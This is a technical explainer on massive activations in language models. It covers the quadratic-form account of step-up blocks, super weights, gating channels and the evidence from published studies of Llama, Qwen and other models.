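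Real models have thousands of channels, which makes the contrast between inputs much greater. With d = 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, λ = 0.6 is a realistic size, because the cosine cannot exceed 1, so a spike of 2,622 from a single block requires an eigenvalue of at least 2,622 / 4,096, or about 0.64.

| Cosine between input and spike direction | Output, λ · d · cos² |
|---|---|
| 1/64 (typical of a random direction) | 0.6 |
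| 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 614 |
| 0.9 | 1,991 |
| 1 | 2,458 |

The squared cosines between an input and d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so for a random input each averages 1/d. The average output of the quadratic form is then λ, or 0.6, which is no larger than an ordinary value in the residual stream. (The exact identity implies that the block itself averages half of that, 0.3, because h and −h are equally likely.)

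A linear map separates the two cases less sharply than a quadratic one. If a linear channel produced 1,990 at a cosine of 0.9, it would produce about 35 at a cosine of 1/64. A block that made its spikes this way would add sizeable values to the same channel on nearly every token. Squaring lets a channel reach the thousands on a few tokens and stay small on the others.

In the table, an output of 100 requires a cosine of about 0.2, 13 times the typical value for a random direction. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions practically never align that well, so a spike token's alignment with s has to come from its embedding or from earlier blocks.

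The derivation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues published in March 2026 ends with the formula λ · √d · cos. This should be λ · d · cos², because the line before it is λ · (s · h)² and s · h equals √d · cos. With λ = 0.6 and a cosine of 0.9, the printed formula gives about 35, too small to count as a massive activation, instead of 1,990. Their explanation relies on the squared version, so the error doesn't affect it.

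Matrices in real models also have other eigenvalues, but these matter little if they are much smaller than λ. Suppose the rest are at most 0.006, a hundredth of λ. An input with a cosine of 0.9 has 19 percent of its squared length of 4,096 in the other directions, so those directions can change the output by at most 0.006 · 4,096 · 0.19, or about 5. In the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, the leading eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

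The formula can also be used to compare spike tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears to reach 802 on the full stop or newline and 2,622 on the first token. λ and d are the same for both tokens, so the ratio of their cosines should be the square root of 802/2,622, which is 0.55. If the first token's cosine were 0.9, the other's would be about 0.5. A moderate difference in direction would thus be enough to make one spike three times as large as the other.

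### Why spike channels rise together

Each unit computes a single number, z_i = SiLU(g_i · h) · (u_i · h), and adds D_ki · z_i to every channel k. If one unit dominates several channels, their symmetric matrices are all multiples of the same matrix:

S_k = D_ki · ½ (g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)

They therefore have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are proportional to the down weights. An input aligned with the common direction s raises all of these channels at once.

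If the unit in the four-channel example also has a down weight of −3 into another channel, the input (2, 0, 0, 0) gives outputs of 180 and −108, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 45 and −27. The ratio is −5/3 both times, the same as the ratio of the down weights. This holds without the approximation, because z_i is the same number for every channel whatever SiLU does to the gate signal.

Llama 3.2 1B comes close to this ideal case. Mao and colleagues calculated from the weights alone which columns of the down-projection should dominate the output on a spike token. The column for unit 1417 accounted for 99.98 percent of the sum of squared coefficients, and the angle between the predicted output and that column was about 0.3 degrees.

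Research on super weights, single weights whose removal badly damages a model, provides further examples. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located them by looking for extreme values at both the input and the output of the down-projection. If a very large z_i is multiplied by a large down weight D_ki, the product accounts for most of the output in channel k.

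Phi-3-mini has six super weights. Three connect unit 808 in an early layer to channels 525, 1113 and 1693, and the other three connect unit 2723, two layers later, to the same channels. Each unit thus acts on several channels at once, as in the ideal case. The example also shows that blocks at different depths can amplify their inputs into the same channels. Blocks in hybrid models would need to do this if they create the repeated spikes.

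In most models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three units share the work. With several strong units, the ratios between the channels can stay fixed for either of two reasons. One is that the units' gate and up rows all lie along the same direction s. Each unit then contributes a multiple of the same square, and the eigenvalue for channel k is approximately a weighted sum of its down weights:

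λ_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · p_i

Here p_i is ‖g_i‖‖u_i‖, with a minus sign if the rows g_i and u_i point in opposite directions. The ratio between channels k and l is then λ_k / λ_l for every input, even if the units' columns have different proportions.

The other possible reason is that the columns have the same proportions, which keeps the ratios fixed even if the units respond to different directions.

The evidence suggests that the strong units have both similar directions and similar columns. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the spike channels have nearly the same leading eigenvector, and Mao and colleagues found that the dominant columns within each model have very similar shapes. In Llama 2 7B, the ratios between the spike channels hardly change from token to token, whereas they would change if the strong units had both different directions and different columns.

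Llama 2 7B has two dominant columns, those of units 7890 and 10411. Yu and colleagues independently found the model's super weight in the column of unit 7890, where it connects to spike channel 2533. In the original Llama 7B, they found that setting the super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75 percent.

A shared direction explains why the spike channels rise together, but not why there are so few of them. A strong unit would raise thousands of channels if its column had thousands of large entries. In Llama 2 7B, however, the hundredth largest activation is only about 1/240 of the largest. Unless other contributions cancel the excess, at most about a hundred of the 4,096 channels can receive more than 1/240 of what the largest channel receives, so the combined column of the strong units must be close to zero almost everywhere. Mao and colleagues found this pattern in the dominant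 columns of all six models they studied, whereas the weight in a randomly chosen column was spread much more evenly.

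## What is the evidence that only a few channels have high gain?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the small number of spike channels by the small number of quadratic forms with high gain. Their argument has four premises:

1. On spike tokens, the output of a step-up block in channel k is close to hᵀ S_k h.
2. Only a few of the block's matrices U_k are large.
3. Each large matrix has one dominant eigenvalue, and the large matrices nearly share the eigenvector that belongs to it.
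4. The blocks between the step-up and step-down blocks add little to the spike channels.

If all four claims are true, an input along the shared eigenvector raises a few channels together, the other channels stay small, and the large values persist until a late block cancels them. Measurements of block outputs support the claim that the middle blocks add little. The quadratic approximation has weaker support, because Mao and colleagues found that it fits only one of their six models well. Researchers can check the claims about the size and shape of the matrices from the weights alone.

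### The norms of the quadratic forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm of U_k for every channel in every feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. With 32 such blocks and 4,096 channels, that makes 131,072 matrices of almost 17 million entries each. The norms don't require building these matrices, because they follow from dot products between the rows of W_gate and W_up:

‖U_k‖² = Σ_i Σ_j D_ki · D_kj · (g_i · g_j) · (u_i · u_j)

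The spike channels have much larger norms than typical channels, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks, which are blocks 4 and 62 in this model. If only the two known spike channels stand out in each of these blocks, then four matrices out of 131,072 have unusually large norms. Block 62 needs high gain because it has to subtract about as much as block 4 added. The spike channels don't have large norms in the blocks between, which helps explain why the middle feed-forward blocks add so little to them.

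Part of this match follows from arithmetic. If the quadratic approximation is accurate, a spike of 2,622 requires a norm of at least 0.64, because the norm is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. The arithmetic does not require other channels to have small norms, so the finding that typical channels have much smaller norms is evidence that high gain is rare. If their norms were equally large but no token came near their eigenvectors, high gain would be common and spikes would be rare because of the inputs.

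Similarly, the norms for Llama 3 8B have distinct peaks at channels 788, 1384 and 4062, the same three channels that carry its massive activations. There are about 11.4 billion ways to choose three channels out of 4,096, so a chance match is very unlikely. However, the comparison relies on reading peaks off a plot, without a numerical threshold for what counts as a large norm.

The weight norms are stronger evidence than a list of spike channels compiled from activations. Such a list covers only the texts that were run, and it doesn't explain why other channels stay small. The weights are the same for every text, so their norms also predict which channels can spike on untested texts. A massive activation in a low-norm channel on even one new text would count against the explanation.

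The published norm plots cover only Llama models, although the researchers also found step-up blocks in Qwen models. Qwen3 14B would be a useful test because an attention block does all the cancelling in that model. If the explanation is right, large norms should appear in its step-up block and in no late feed-forward block.

### What random weights would produce

A calculation with random weights shows how unusual these norms are. Suppose that all entries of the three weight matrices are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and that entries of the same matrix have the same variance. In the formula for ‖U_k‖², the terms that pair two different units then have random signs and almost cancel. This leaves

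‖U_k‖² ≈ Σ_i D_ki² · ‖g_i‖² · ‖u_i‖²

The rows g_i and u_i are the same for every channel, so only the down weights make the norms differ between channels. A sum of 11,008 squared Gaussian numbers has a relative standard deviation of √(2/11,008), or 1.3 percent. Taking the square root halves this, so the norms would vary by only about 0.7 percent across channels, and the largest of the 4,096 would be about 2.4 percent above the average.

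Random initialization therefore can't explain why a few norms are far above the rest. The model must have learned them, which agrees with the finding that the Pythia models have no spikes before training.

Random down-projection weights would also limit how far one channel's output could exceed the others, and showing this doesn't require the quadratic approximation. For a given input, unit i produces a number z_i, and channel k receives the sum of D_ki · z_i over all units, where D_ki is the down-projection weight from unit i to channel k. If these weights are random and unrelated to the input, the sums are Gaussian with the same spread in every channel, however large some of the z_i are. The largest of 4,096 such sums would be about six times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value in the residual stream is about 13,000 times the median. The few spike channels must therefore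 come from learned structure in the down-projection.

### What a norm can miss

Even a symmetric matrix can have a large Frobenius norm and low gain, because the norm adds up contributions from all directions, while a spike requires strong amplification in one. The Frobenius norm of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be up to 64 times its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

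Matrices with the same norm can have very different maximum outputs. If a matrix with a norm of 0.64 is symmetric and rank-one, its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.64 in magnitude, and the best-aligned input produces an output of about 2,620. If its entries are instead independent Gaussians, the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is only about 2.2 percent of the norm, and no input can produce an output of more than about 58.

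The absolute norm of a quadratic form can be a misleading guide to the size of its outputs. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a random quadratic form has a norm of about 3.4 if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, which is common at the start of training. That norm is well above the minimum of 0.64 needed for the spike in Llama 2 7B, but the random form would typically produce outputs of only about 3.

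Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limitation when compressing models in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*. Methods that minimize the Frobenius norm of the compression error can still leave a large error in a single direction. They argue that these directional errors affect signals travelling through the residual stream more than the overall error does, and that this helps explain why the compressed models performed poorly.

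In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a single dominant eigenvalue of S_k in the spike channels but no such outlier in the other channels, which shows that the gain in the spike channels is concentrated in one direction. They plotted the eigenvalues only for this model, so the evidence that high-gain forms are nearly rank-one covers fewer models than the evidence from norms.

Norms and eigenvalues don't show whether any token reaches the amplified direction. A channel with a huge eigenvalue could still never spike if its eigenvector were far from every input the block receives. The number of high-gain channels is therefore an upper limit on the number that the block can make spike. In Llama 2 7B, the high-gain channels are the same ones that spike, so none seem to go unused.

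Norms computed from the raw gate and up matrices would also leave out any amplification by the RMSNorm before the block, such as the amplification Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

### Evidence for a shared direction

The activations fit the finding that the spike channels have nearly the same leading eigenvector. In Llama 2 7B, each of the two largest values has a standard deviation across texts equal to 5.5 percent of its average, as we would expect if a single number determined the height of both spikes.

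Activations alone, however, are a weak test of whether two eigenvectors coincide, because the ratio between two channels' activations can be nearly constant across tokens even when their eigenvectors are quite different. Suppose the eigenvectors of two spike channels are 30 degrees apart, and one token's input has a cosine of 0.9 to the first eigenvector while another's has a cosine of 0.5. If the rest of each input points in a random direction, the ratio will typically differ by only about 3 percent between the tokens, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given vector. Comparing the eigenvectors directly is much more informative.

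Separate research also points to a single direction. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) approximates parts of several recent models by matrices. A matrix lengthens an input most when the input lies along its leading right singular vector, and the resulting output lies along its leading left singular vector. The paper reports that a layer's leading singular direction predicts the sudden growth of token norms, and that alignment with the leading right singular vector triggers this growth.

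This is what the quadratic explanation would predict. Let c be the vector of the channels' leading eigenvalues, with zeros for channels that have no high gain. The output of a step-up block is then approximately

F(h) ≈ c · (s · h)²

and its matrix of derivatives at h is

J = 2 (s · h) · c sᵀ

J has rank one. Its right singular vector is the spike direction s, and its left singular vector is parallel to c, which is nonzero only in the spike channels. A matrix fitted near a spike token should therefore recover the same direction as the quadratic forms. Their agreement is evidence for a single trigger direction, but a linear approximation can't show whether the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with s.

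Wang and colleagues also found that negative eigenvalues of a late layer explain why the large norms disappear. An input along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue produces an output in the opposite direction, which a step-down block needs to cancel a spike.

### Strong units and the channels they feed

The sum λ_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · p_i approximates the leading eigenvalue of channel k. A term in the sum is large only if unit i is strong, meaning its gate and up rows are long, and its down weight into channel k is large. Several groups have measured these factors in Llama 2 7B in different ways, and three of them identified the same unit, number 7890 in the second layer.

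| Source | What they examined | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Extreme values entering and leaving the down-projection | The weight from unit 7890 to channel 2533 |
| *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* | Lengths of the gate and up rows | A small set of units, including 7890 |
| *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* | Down weights of unit 7890 | Mostly near zero, with a few large ones, including the one into channel 2533 |
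| Mao and colleagues | Products of gate, up and down weights for one input channel | Units 7890 and 10411 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Norms of the quadratic forms | The spike channels, fed by units with large down weights and nearly collinear rows |

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* calls units with exceptionally long gate and up rows super neurons. One of them is unit 7890, whose down weights are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. Its down column is therefore concentrated on a few channels.

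All these studies examined the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other models. But the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring, because Yu and colleagues started from activations, while the others found the structure in the weights.

Few channels have high gain because few intermediate units are strong, and each strong unit writes strongly to few channels. If a block had two strong units and each wrote strongly to three channels, at most six channels would have high gain. There would be fewer if the units wrote to the same channels, which is common. Yu and colleagues published the positions of 21 super weights in nine models. These weights belong to 17 units but feed only 11 channels.

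| Model | Super weights | Units | Channels fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 1 | 3968 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3 | 5633 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 4743 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 2 | 1764 |
| OLMo 7B | 4 | 4 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 | 525, 1113, 1693 |

The four units in OLMo 7B are in the second, third, eighth and 25th layers, but all feed channel 269, so a model can have more strong units without having more spike channels. The super weights in Llama 2 7B and 13B are in blocks 4 and 8, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified as the step-up blocks.

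The list probably overstates the concentration. Yu and colleagues searched for the weights behind the largest activations and stopped once removing those weights had suppressed the activations, so they could have missed weaker spike channels. The list includes channel 2533 but not 1415 for Llama 2 7B, and 4743 but not 2100 for Llama 2 13B, although all four are spike channels.

Mao and colleagues found dominant columns in model families without published norm plots, such as Qwen and Mistral, which extends the evidence on units to those families. They considered only the three strongest candidates in each model, so they could not have found more than three per model. But the contrast between these columns and randomly chosen ones doesn't depend on that limit.

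### Removing and restoring super weights

Removing a super weight tests how much of a spike depends on a single connection. Yu and colleagues did this in 2024 with the original Llama 7B, whose super weight connects unit 7003 in the third layer to channel 3968. Without it, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on the WikiText-2 dataset. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Removing 7,000 other large weights instead, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2 percent.

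Deleting the weight removes one term, D_ki · z_i, from the sum that reaches the channel. The massive activation shrank by 75 percent, so this term supplied about three quarters of it. Other units or later blocks must have supplied the rest.

The drop in accuracy overstates how much the model depends on the massive activation, because the super weight acts on every token, including those without massive activations. Yu and colleagues separated the two effects by leaving the weight at zero and restoring the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50 percent, recovering about 42 percent of the loss.

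Even this figure may be too high. The repaired model's HellaSwag and Winogrande scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model so badly damaged that its perplexity on WikiText-2 was still 721. The matches may be an error in the published table. On the other five tasks, restoring the spike recovered only about 31 percent of the loss.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal at previously published positions in five models, and all five broke down. In OLMo 7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In five other models, they chose the weights by size, and removing the two largest down weights in each had no measurable effect.

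The formula for λ_k shows that a large down weight matters only if its unit also produces a large signal, so size alone is a poor guide. Removing the largest down weights from Qwen2.5 1.5B did no harm, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo 1B. Subramanian and colleagues infer that the super-weight effect does not extend to all language models, but searching by size can't establish this. Mao and colleagues had found dominant columns in two of the unaffected models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Removing the largest weights within those columns would be a more direct test.

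Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the important weight positions depend on the text. They ran 1,000 samples through OLMo 1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the down-projections. The same nine positions appeared in every sample, which supports treating the spikes as a property of the weights. However, the nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, and a ranking of the largest spikes doesn't show whether all nine produce massive activations.

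Restoring a block's output takes more than restoring its super weight, according to Zagitov and colleagues. They compressed the down-projection of block 4 in Llama 2 7B by keeping only the strongest of its 4,096 singular directions. They then used a second compression method, which preserved 95 percent of the original activation magnitude, to identify a larger set of important weights. Restoring the super weight alone required at least 1,500 directions, and restoring the larger set required almost all of them. The results were similar in layer 17, which has no known super weight.

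This experiment measured how accurately individual weights were recovered, so its conclusion about activations is indirect. Other results support that conclusion. Removing the super weight from Llama 7B left a quarter of the spike, so other weights must contribute. In Llama 2 7B, restoring only the weight into channel 2533 can't bring back the spike in channel 1415. These findings are compatible with a small number of high-gain channels, but they show that a channel's gain can depend on more than one weight.

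The choice of matrix matters when looking for high gain. The down-projection has about 45 million entries, so a single large one adds little to the overall norm, and compression can easily lose it. The matrix U_k multiplies each down weight by the gate and up rows of its unit, so a large weight from a strong unit stands out.

A channel may not need a dominant weight to have high gain. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo 1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance by distributing the deleted weight's function over a new set of weights, without restoring the weight itself. A row of the down-projection contains all the weights into one channel, so many modest weights could in principle replace one large term in the sum for λ_k. The post reports recovered performance, which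 doesn't establish that the massive activation returned. If the activation did return, the concentration of gain in one or two units would be a result of training, since the architecture would allow the same gain from many weaker units.

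## Does the account hold when the gate is not close to the identity?

The explanation's first premise is that a step-up block acts on spike tokens as a quadratic form. This holds if SiLU passes the important gate signals almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this condition on 1,024 sampled sentences in Llama 2 7B. In October 2026, Mao and colleagues checked it in six models and concluded that only Llama 2 7B comes close to meeting it. They proposed instead that a single input channel switches on the massive activations.

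However, their check covers all intermediate units at once, and only a few of them feed the spike channels. The quadratic form may still be accurate for those few, but no published measurement shows whether it is.

### How much SiLU changes the gate signals

Mao and colleagues fed each model five sequences of five random tokens and examined the first token of each, which was a spike token. At the step-up block, they compared the vector of gate signals, W_gate h, with the same vector after SiLU by computing the cosine similarity between the two and the ratio of their lengths. Both measures would be 1 if SiLU left the vector unchanged.

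| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The last column multiplies the two measures, which gives a quantity that is easier to interpret. SiLU multiplies each signal x by σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a fraction between 0 and 1. If x_i is the gate signal of unit i, then for any single token

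cosine · ratio = Σ_i x_i² · σ(x_i) / Σ_i x_i²

The product is therefore the average fraction that SiLU lets through, with each unit weighted by its squared gate signal. (The products in the table are approximate, because the published figures are averages over five tokens.)

By this measure, SiLU lets through about 79 percent in Llama 2 7B but only about 4 percent in the two Qwen-based models. The gates in the Qwen-based models are mostly closed, many of them firmly. SiLU passes at least half of any positive signal, so negative signals must account for at least 92 percent of the squared length in those two models.

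The result is consistent with what Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured. They reported near-identity behaviour only for Llama 2 7B and wrote that other models share the mechanism but differ in the details. But the result means that their derivation doesn't automatically apply to Qwen models.

### The theorem about one large input channel

Mao and colleagues searched the input to the step-up block for the cause of the spikes. In one of the random sequences for Llama 3.2 1B, the first token had a value of 8.807 in channel 894, and no other channel exceeded 2 in magnitude. On the four later tokens, channel 894 ranged from −0.763 to 1.029. They call such a channel the massive activation gating channel, or MAGC.

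Their theorem describes what happens when one input channel c has a large value x while the other channels stay fixed. Let g_ic and u_ic be the entries of unit i's gate and up rows for that channel. The unit's two signals are then

gate signal = g_ic · x + b_i

up signal = u_ic · x + b′_i

where b_i and b′_i are the contributions of all the other channels. As x grows, these contributions become negligible. SiLU then passes the gate signal in full if g_ic is positive and blocks it if g_ic is negative, so the output in channel k approaches

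F(h)_k ≈ x² · Σ_i D_ki · g_ic · u_ic, summed over units with g_ic > 0

For large negative x, the same formula applies to the units with negative g_ic. In both cases the output is x² times a fixed mixture of down-projection columns. The coefficient of unit i is α_i = g_ic · u_ic · ‖D_i‖, where ‖D_i‖ is the length of its column.

The entry of U_k in row c and column c is the same sum taken over all units, so the theorem describes the quadratic form along one coordinate axis with the closed units removed. In both explanations the output grows quadratically, but they differ on whether the closed units can be ignored and whether one channel is enough to describe the input.

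The theorem applies to every input channel of every SwiGLU block, so it can't explain massive activations without some further fact about the weights. Mao and colleagues looked for that fact by calculating the coefficients for all 2,048 input channels in Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how concentrated the coefficients are with

R = log m + Σ_i p_i · log p_i, where p_i = α_i² / Σ_j α_j²

R ranges from 0, when all m units have coefficients of the same size, to log m, when only one unit contributes. With 8,192 units, the maximum is 9.011. Channel 894 had an R of 9.009, the highest of all channels, because unit 1417 accounts for almost the entire sum of squared coefficients. The average over all channels was 2.908, the value R would have if about 450 units contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

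A high R means that a channel drives one unit almost exclusively. The effect may still be weak, because multiplying all the coefficients by the same number leaves R unchanged.

### Gating channels in six models

Mao and colleagues found a candidate gating channel in each of the six models. The table uses the block numbers introduced earlier.

| Model | Step-up block | Gating channel | Sign of the large value | Dominant units |
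|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 894 | + | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 4 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 6 | 2 | − | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 |

The sign is arbitrary, because reversing a channel's sign in the embeddings and in every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

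The block for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B, matches the one that Shi and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The block for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't match as well. Shi and colleagues placed the jump for Llama 3.1 8B in the sixth layer instead of the second.

How the researchers selected these channels limits what the table can prove. They averaged the block's input over the random sequences, separately for the first and second tokens, and chose the channel where the two averages differed most. This rule finds the channel that best distinguishes a spike token from an ordinary one, whether or not that channel causes the spike.

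Mao and colleagues adjusted the rule for QwQ-32B because several of the channels with the largest differences were spike channels that already carried large values from the residual stream. They went through the ten largest differences and took the first channel that was not a spike channel.

The way the researchers chose dominant units also guarantees part of the result. Of the three strongest candidates in each model, they kept only the columns whose cosine similarity to the actual output was above 0.9 in magnitude, so the remaining columns necessarily resemble the massive activations. The result for Llama 3.2 1B is stronger because the weights alone are enough to identify one unit.

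### Is a large value in the gating channel enough?

Mao and colleagues tested channel 894 by feeding random vectors to the step-up block of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew each value from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large numbers, and gave it a random sign. When they swapped the vector's largest value into channel 894, the output showed massive activations, the largest about 400. No massive activations appeared when they swapped the same value into channel 0 or 1742 instead.

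Some of these inputs may be impossible in the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that RMSNorm limits every channel to √d before the learned scales are applied, a limit of about 45 in Llama 3.2 1B. The main experiment used a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1, and the largest positive value among 2,048 draws from it is typically around 1,500.

If the output grows quadratically, 400 is much too small for an input of that size, so the researchers probably rescaled the vectors first. But even at the length that RMSNorm produces, a vector's largest value would often be above 20, more than twice the 8.8 of real first tokens.

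They also ran a milder version with a shape parameter of 5, where the largest positive value before rescaling is typically only 3 or 4, well within the possible range. The largest output fell to about 40, below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation.

The experiment shows that the block responds differently to channel 894 than to the two comparison channels. A large enough value in channel 894 produces the right pattern even when the rest of the input is random. It is still unclear whether a realistic value would produce a massive activation without contributions from the other channels.

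### Is a large value necessary?

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues ran ten natural sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and overwrote the first token's value in channel 894 at the input to the step-up block, leaving everything else unchanged. They then measured the sink score in the next layer, which is the share of attention the first token receives, averaged over all heads and tokens.

| Value in channel 894 | Sink score |
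|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

The standard deviation across sentences stayed below 0.03. The drop to 0.46 is larger than it may look, because the first token always receives some attention. In a ten-token sentence, for example, attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would give it a score of 0.29.

The later tokens in the random sequence had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and they didn't spike. A first token given a value in that range keeps its full sink score. A large value in the gating channel is therefore not necessary for the sink, and something else in the first token's input must set it apart from later tokens. A strongly negative value weakens the sink, but ordinary tokens have values far above −7.5, so this can't explain why they don't spike.

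The experiment is less informative about the massive activations. RMSNorm removes most differences in their height before the attention block, so a spike could shrink from 400 to 40 and barely change the sink score. Mao and colleagues show that the activations are present when channel 894 is at 25 and absent when it is at −25, but both values are far outside the range of the tokens they examined. Plotting spike height for values between −2.5 and 8.81 would show directly how much it depends on the channel.

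### What a spike direction would predict

The explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues makes a prediction about this experiment. If the output depends on the alignment s · h between the input and a spike direction s, then changing one channel moves s · h up or down in proportion:

s · h = s_c · (x + b)

Here x is the value in channel 894, s_c is the entry of s for that channel, and b is the contribution of all other channels, on the same scale as x. Once x falls below −b, the alignment becomes negative and the gate closes.

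The sink collapses between −2.5 and −7.5, which suggests that b is roughly between 2.5 and 7.5. The other channels would then supply between 22 and 46 percent of the alignment on an unmodified first token. Setting channel 894 to zero would leave between 5 and 21 percent of the spike, so a spike of 400 would fall to between about 20 and 85. That would usually be too small to count as a massive activation but still far larger than ordinary values.

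This is an inference from the published sink scores, and it assumes that one unit dominates and that its gate and up rows are collinear. The weight scan supports the first assumption for Llama 3.2 1B, but evidence for the second comes from Llama 2 7B.

The same estimate shows why the gate matters. Under the plain quadratic form, the spike would return at −25, at between 1.2 and 4 times its original height. Mao and colleagues found no massive activations there, so their emphasis on the gate is justified. The results of the sweep fit a one-sided version of the formula best:

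F(h)_k ≈ λ_k · (s · h)² if s · h is positive, and about 0 if it is negative

For real spike tokens, which lie on the positive side, this gives the same output as the plain version.

Other studies also suggest that the first token's signal is spread over more than one channel. In Llama 3.1 8B, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* found that the hidden state at the first position already points in a fairly stable direction after the first layer, before its norm rises sharply in the second layer's feed-forward block.

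The learned scales of RMSNorm may exaggerate how unusual a channel is. Shi and colleagues found that, at the layer where massive activations emerge in Qwen3-4B, the first token's normalized input is unusually concentrated in channels with large scales. Mao and colleagues measured inputs after this scaling, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues moved the scales into the weight matrices. The same channel can therefore be an outlier under one convention but not the other. The alignment s · h doesn't depend on this choice, as long as the direction is rescaled to match.

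Mao and colleagues acknowledge that in some models the behavior is spread over several channels or columns, and that these models may need a multi-channel explanation. A spike direction is already such an explanation. A gating channel would then be the coordinate in which the spike direction is easiest to see.

### The units that feed the spike channels

The low cosine similarities in the Qwen models may be weak evidence about the spike channels, because the measure ignores where each unit's output goes. Suppose a block has one unit with a gate signal of 20 and 100 units with gate signals of −8. SiLU leaves the first signal almost unchanged and brings the others close to zero. The cosine similarity and the length ratio are then both 0.24, about as low as in Qwen2.5 1.5B. But if the 100 units with negative signals have no connection to channel k, the quadratic form for that channel is almost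 exact.

The units behind a spike probably have open gates, because SiLU never returns a value below −0.28. A unit with a closed gate can therefore produce a large product only if its up signal is very large.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has the lowest cosine similarity, the largest down weights reach only 1.20. For the model's three dominant units to produce a value of 100 in a spike channel, the product of the SiLU output and the up signal must be about 28 in at least one unit. If that unit's gate and up signals are equally large, each is about 5.3, and SiLU passes 99.5 percent of the gate signal. If the gate signal were negative, the up signal would have to be at least 100 in magnitude.

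*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* gives direct evidence that an important unit is open in Llama 2 7B. It tracked unit 7890, one of the dominant units in the table above, across token positions. The first token's input had a high positive cosine similarity to the unit's gate row and produced a very large up signal. On later tokens, either the similarity was low or the up signal was negligible.

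Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, identified important units without assuming anything about SiLU. They ranked units by how much each one added to the residual stream on the beginning-of-sequence token, then set the top candidates to zero to see whether the token's large norm shrank. They found units 7890 and 10411 in Llama 2 7B, and units 198 and 2427 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Mao and colleagues used a quite different method, based on the weights for a single input channel, and found the same pairs in Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

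Most of the other units in a step-up block seem to matter much less. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) selected the five units with the largest products on the beginning-of-sequence token in Llama 3 8B. Setting their gate and up rows to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 73.0 to 39.4 percent. Setting all the other rows in that block to zero instead left accuracy at 71.0 percent. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single unit was enough to hold accuracy close to its original level.

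Average perplexity in Llama 3 8B rose from 8.2 to 21.0 when only five units remained, so the other units do contribute to the model's predictions. But a measure that treats all 14,336 units alike mostly describes units with little influence on the spikes.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the mixture-of-experts model of that name, describes a similar problem, in which the activations of a few experts became extremely large during training. The norms of these experts' gate and up signals did not differ significantly from those of normal experts. Only the entry-by-entry product of the two signals was abnormal, so statistics on either signal alone would not have revealed the problem.

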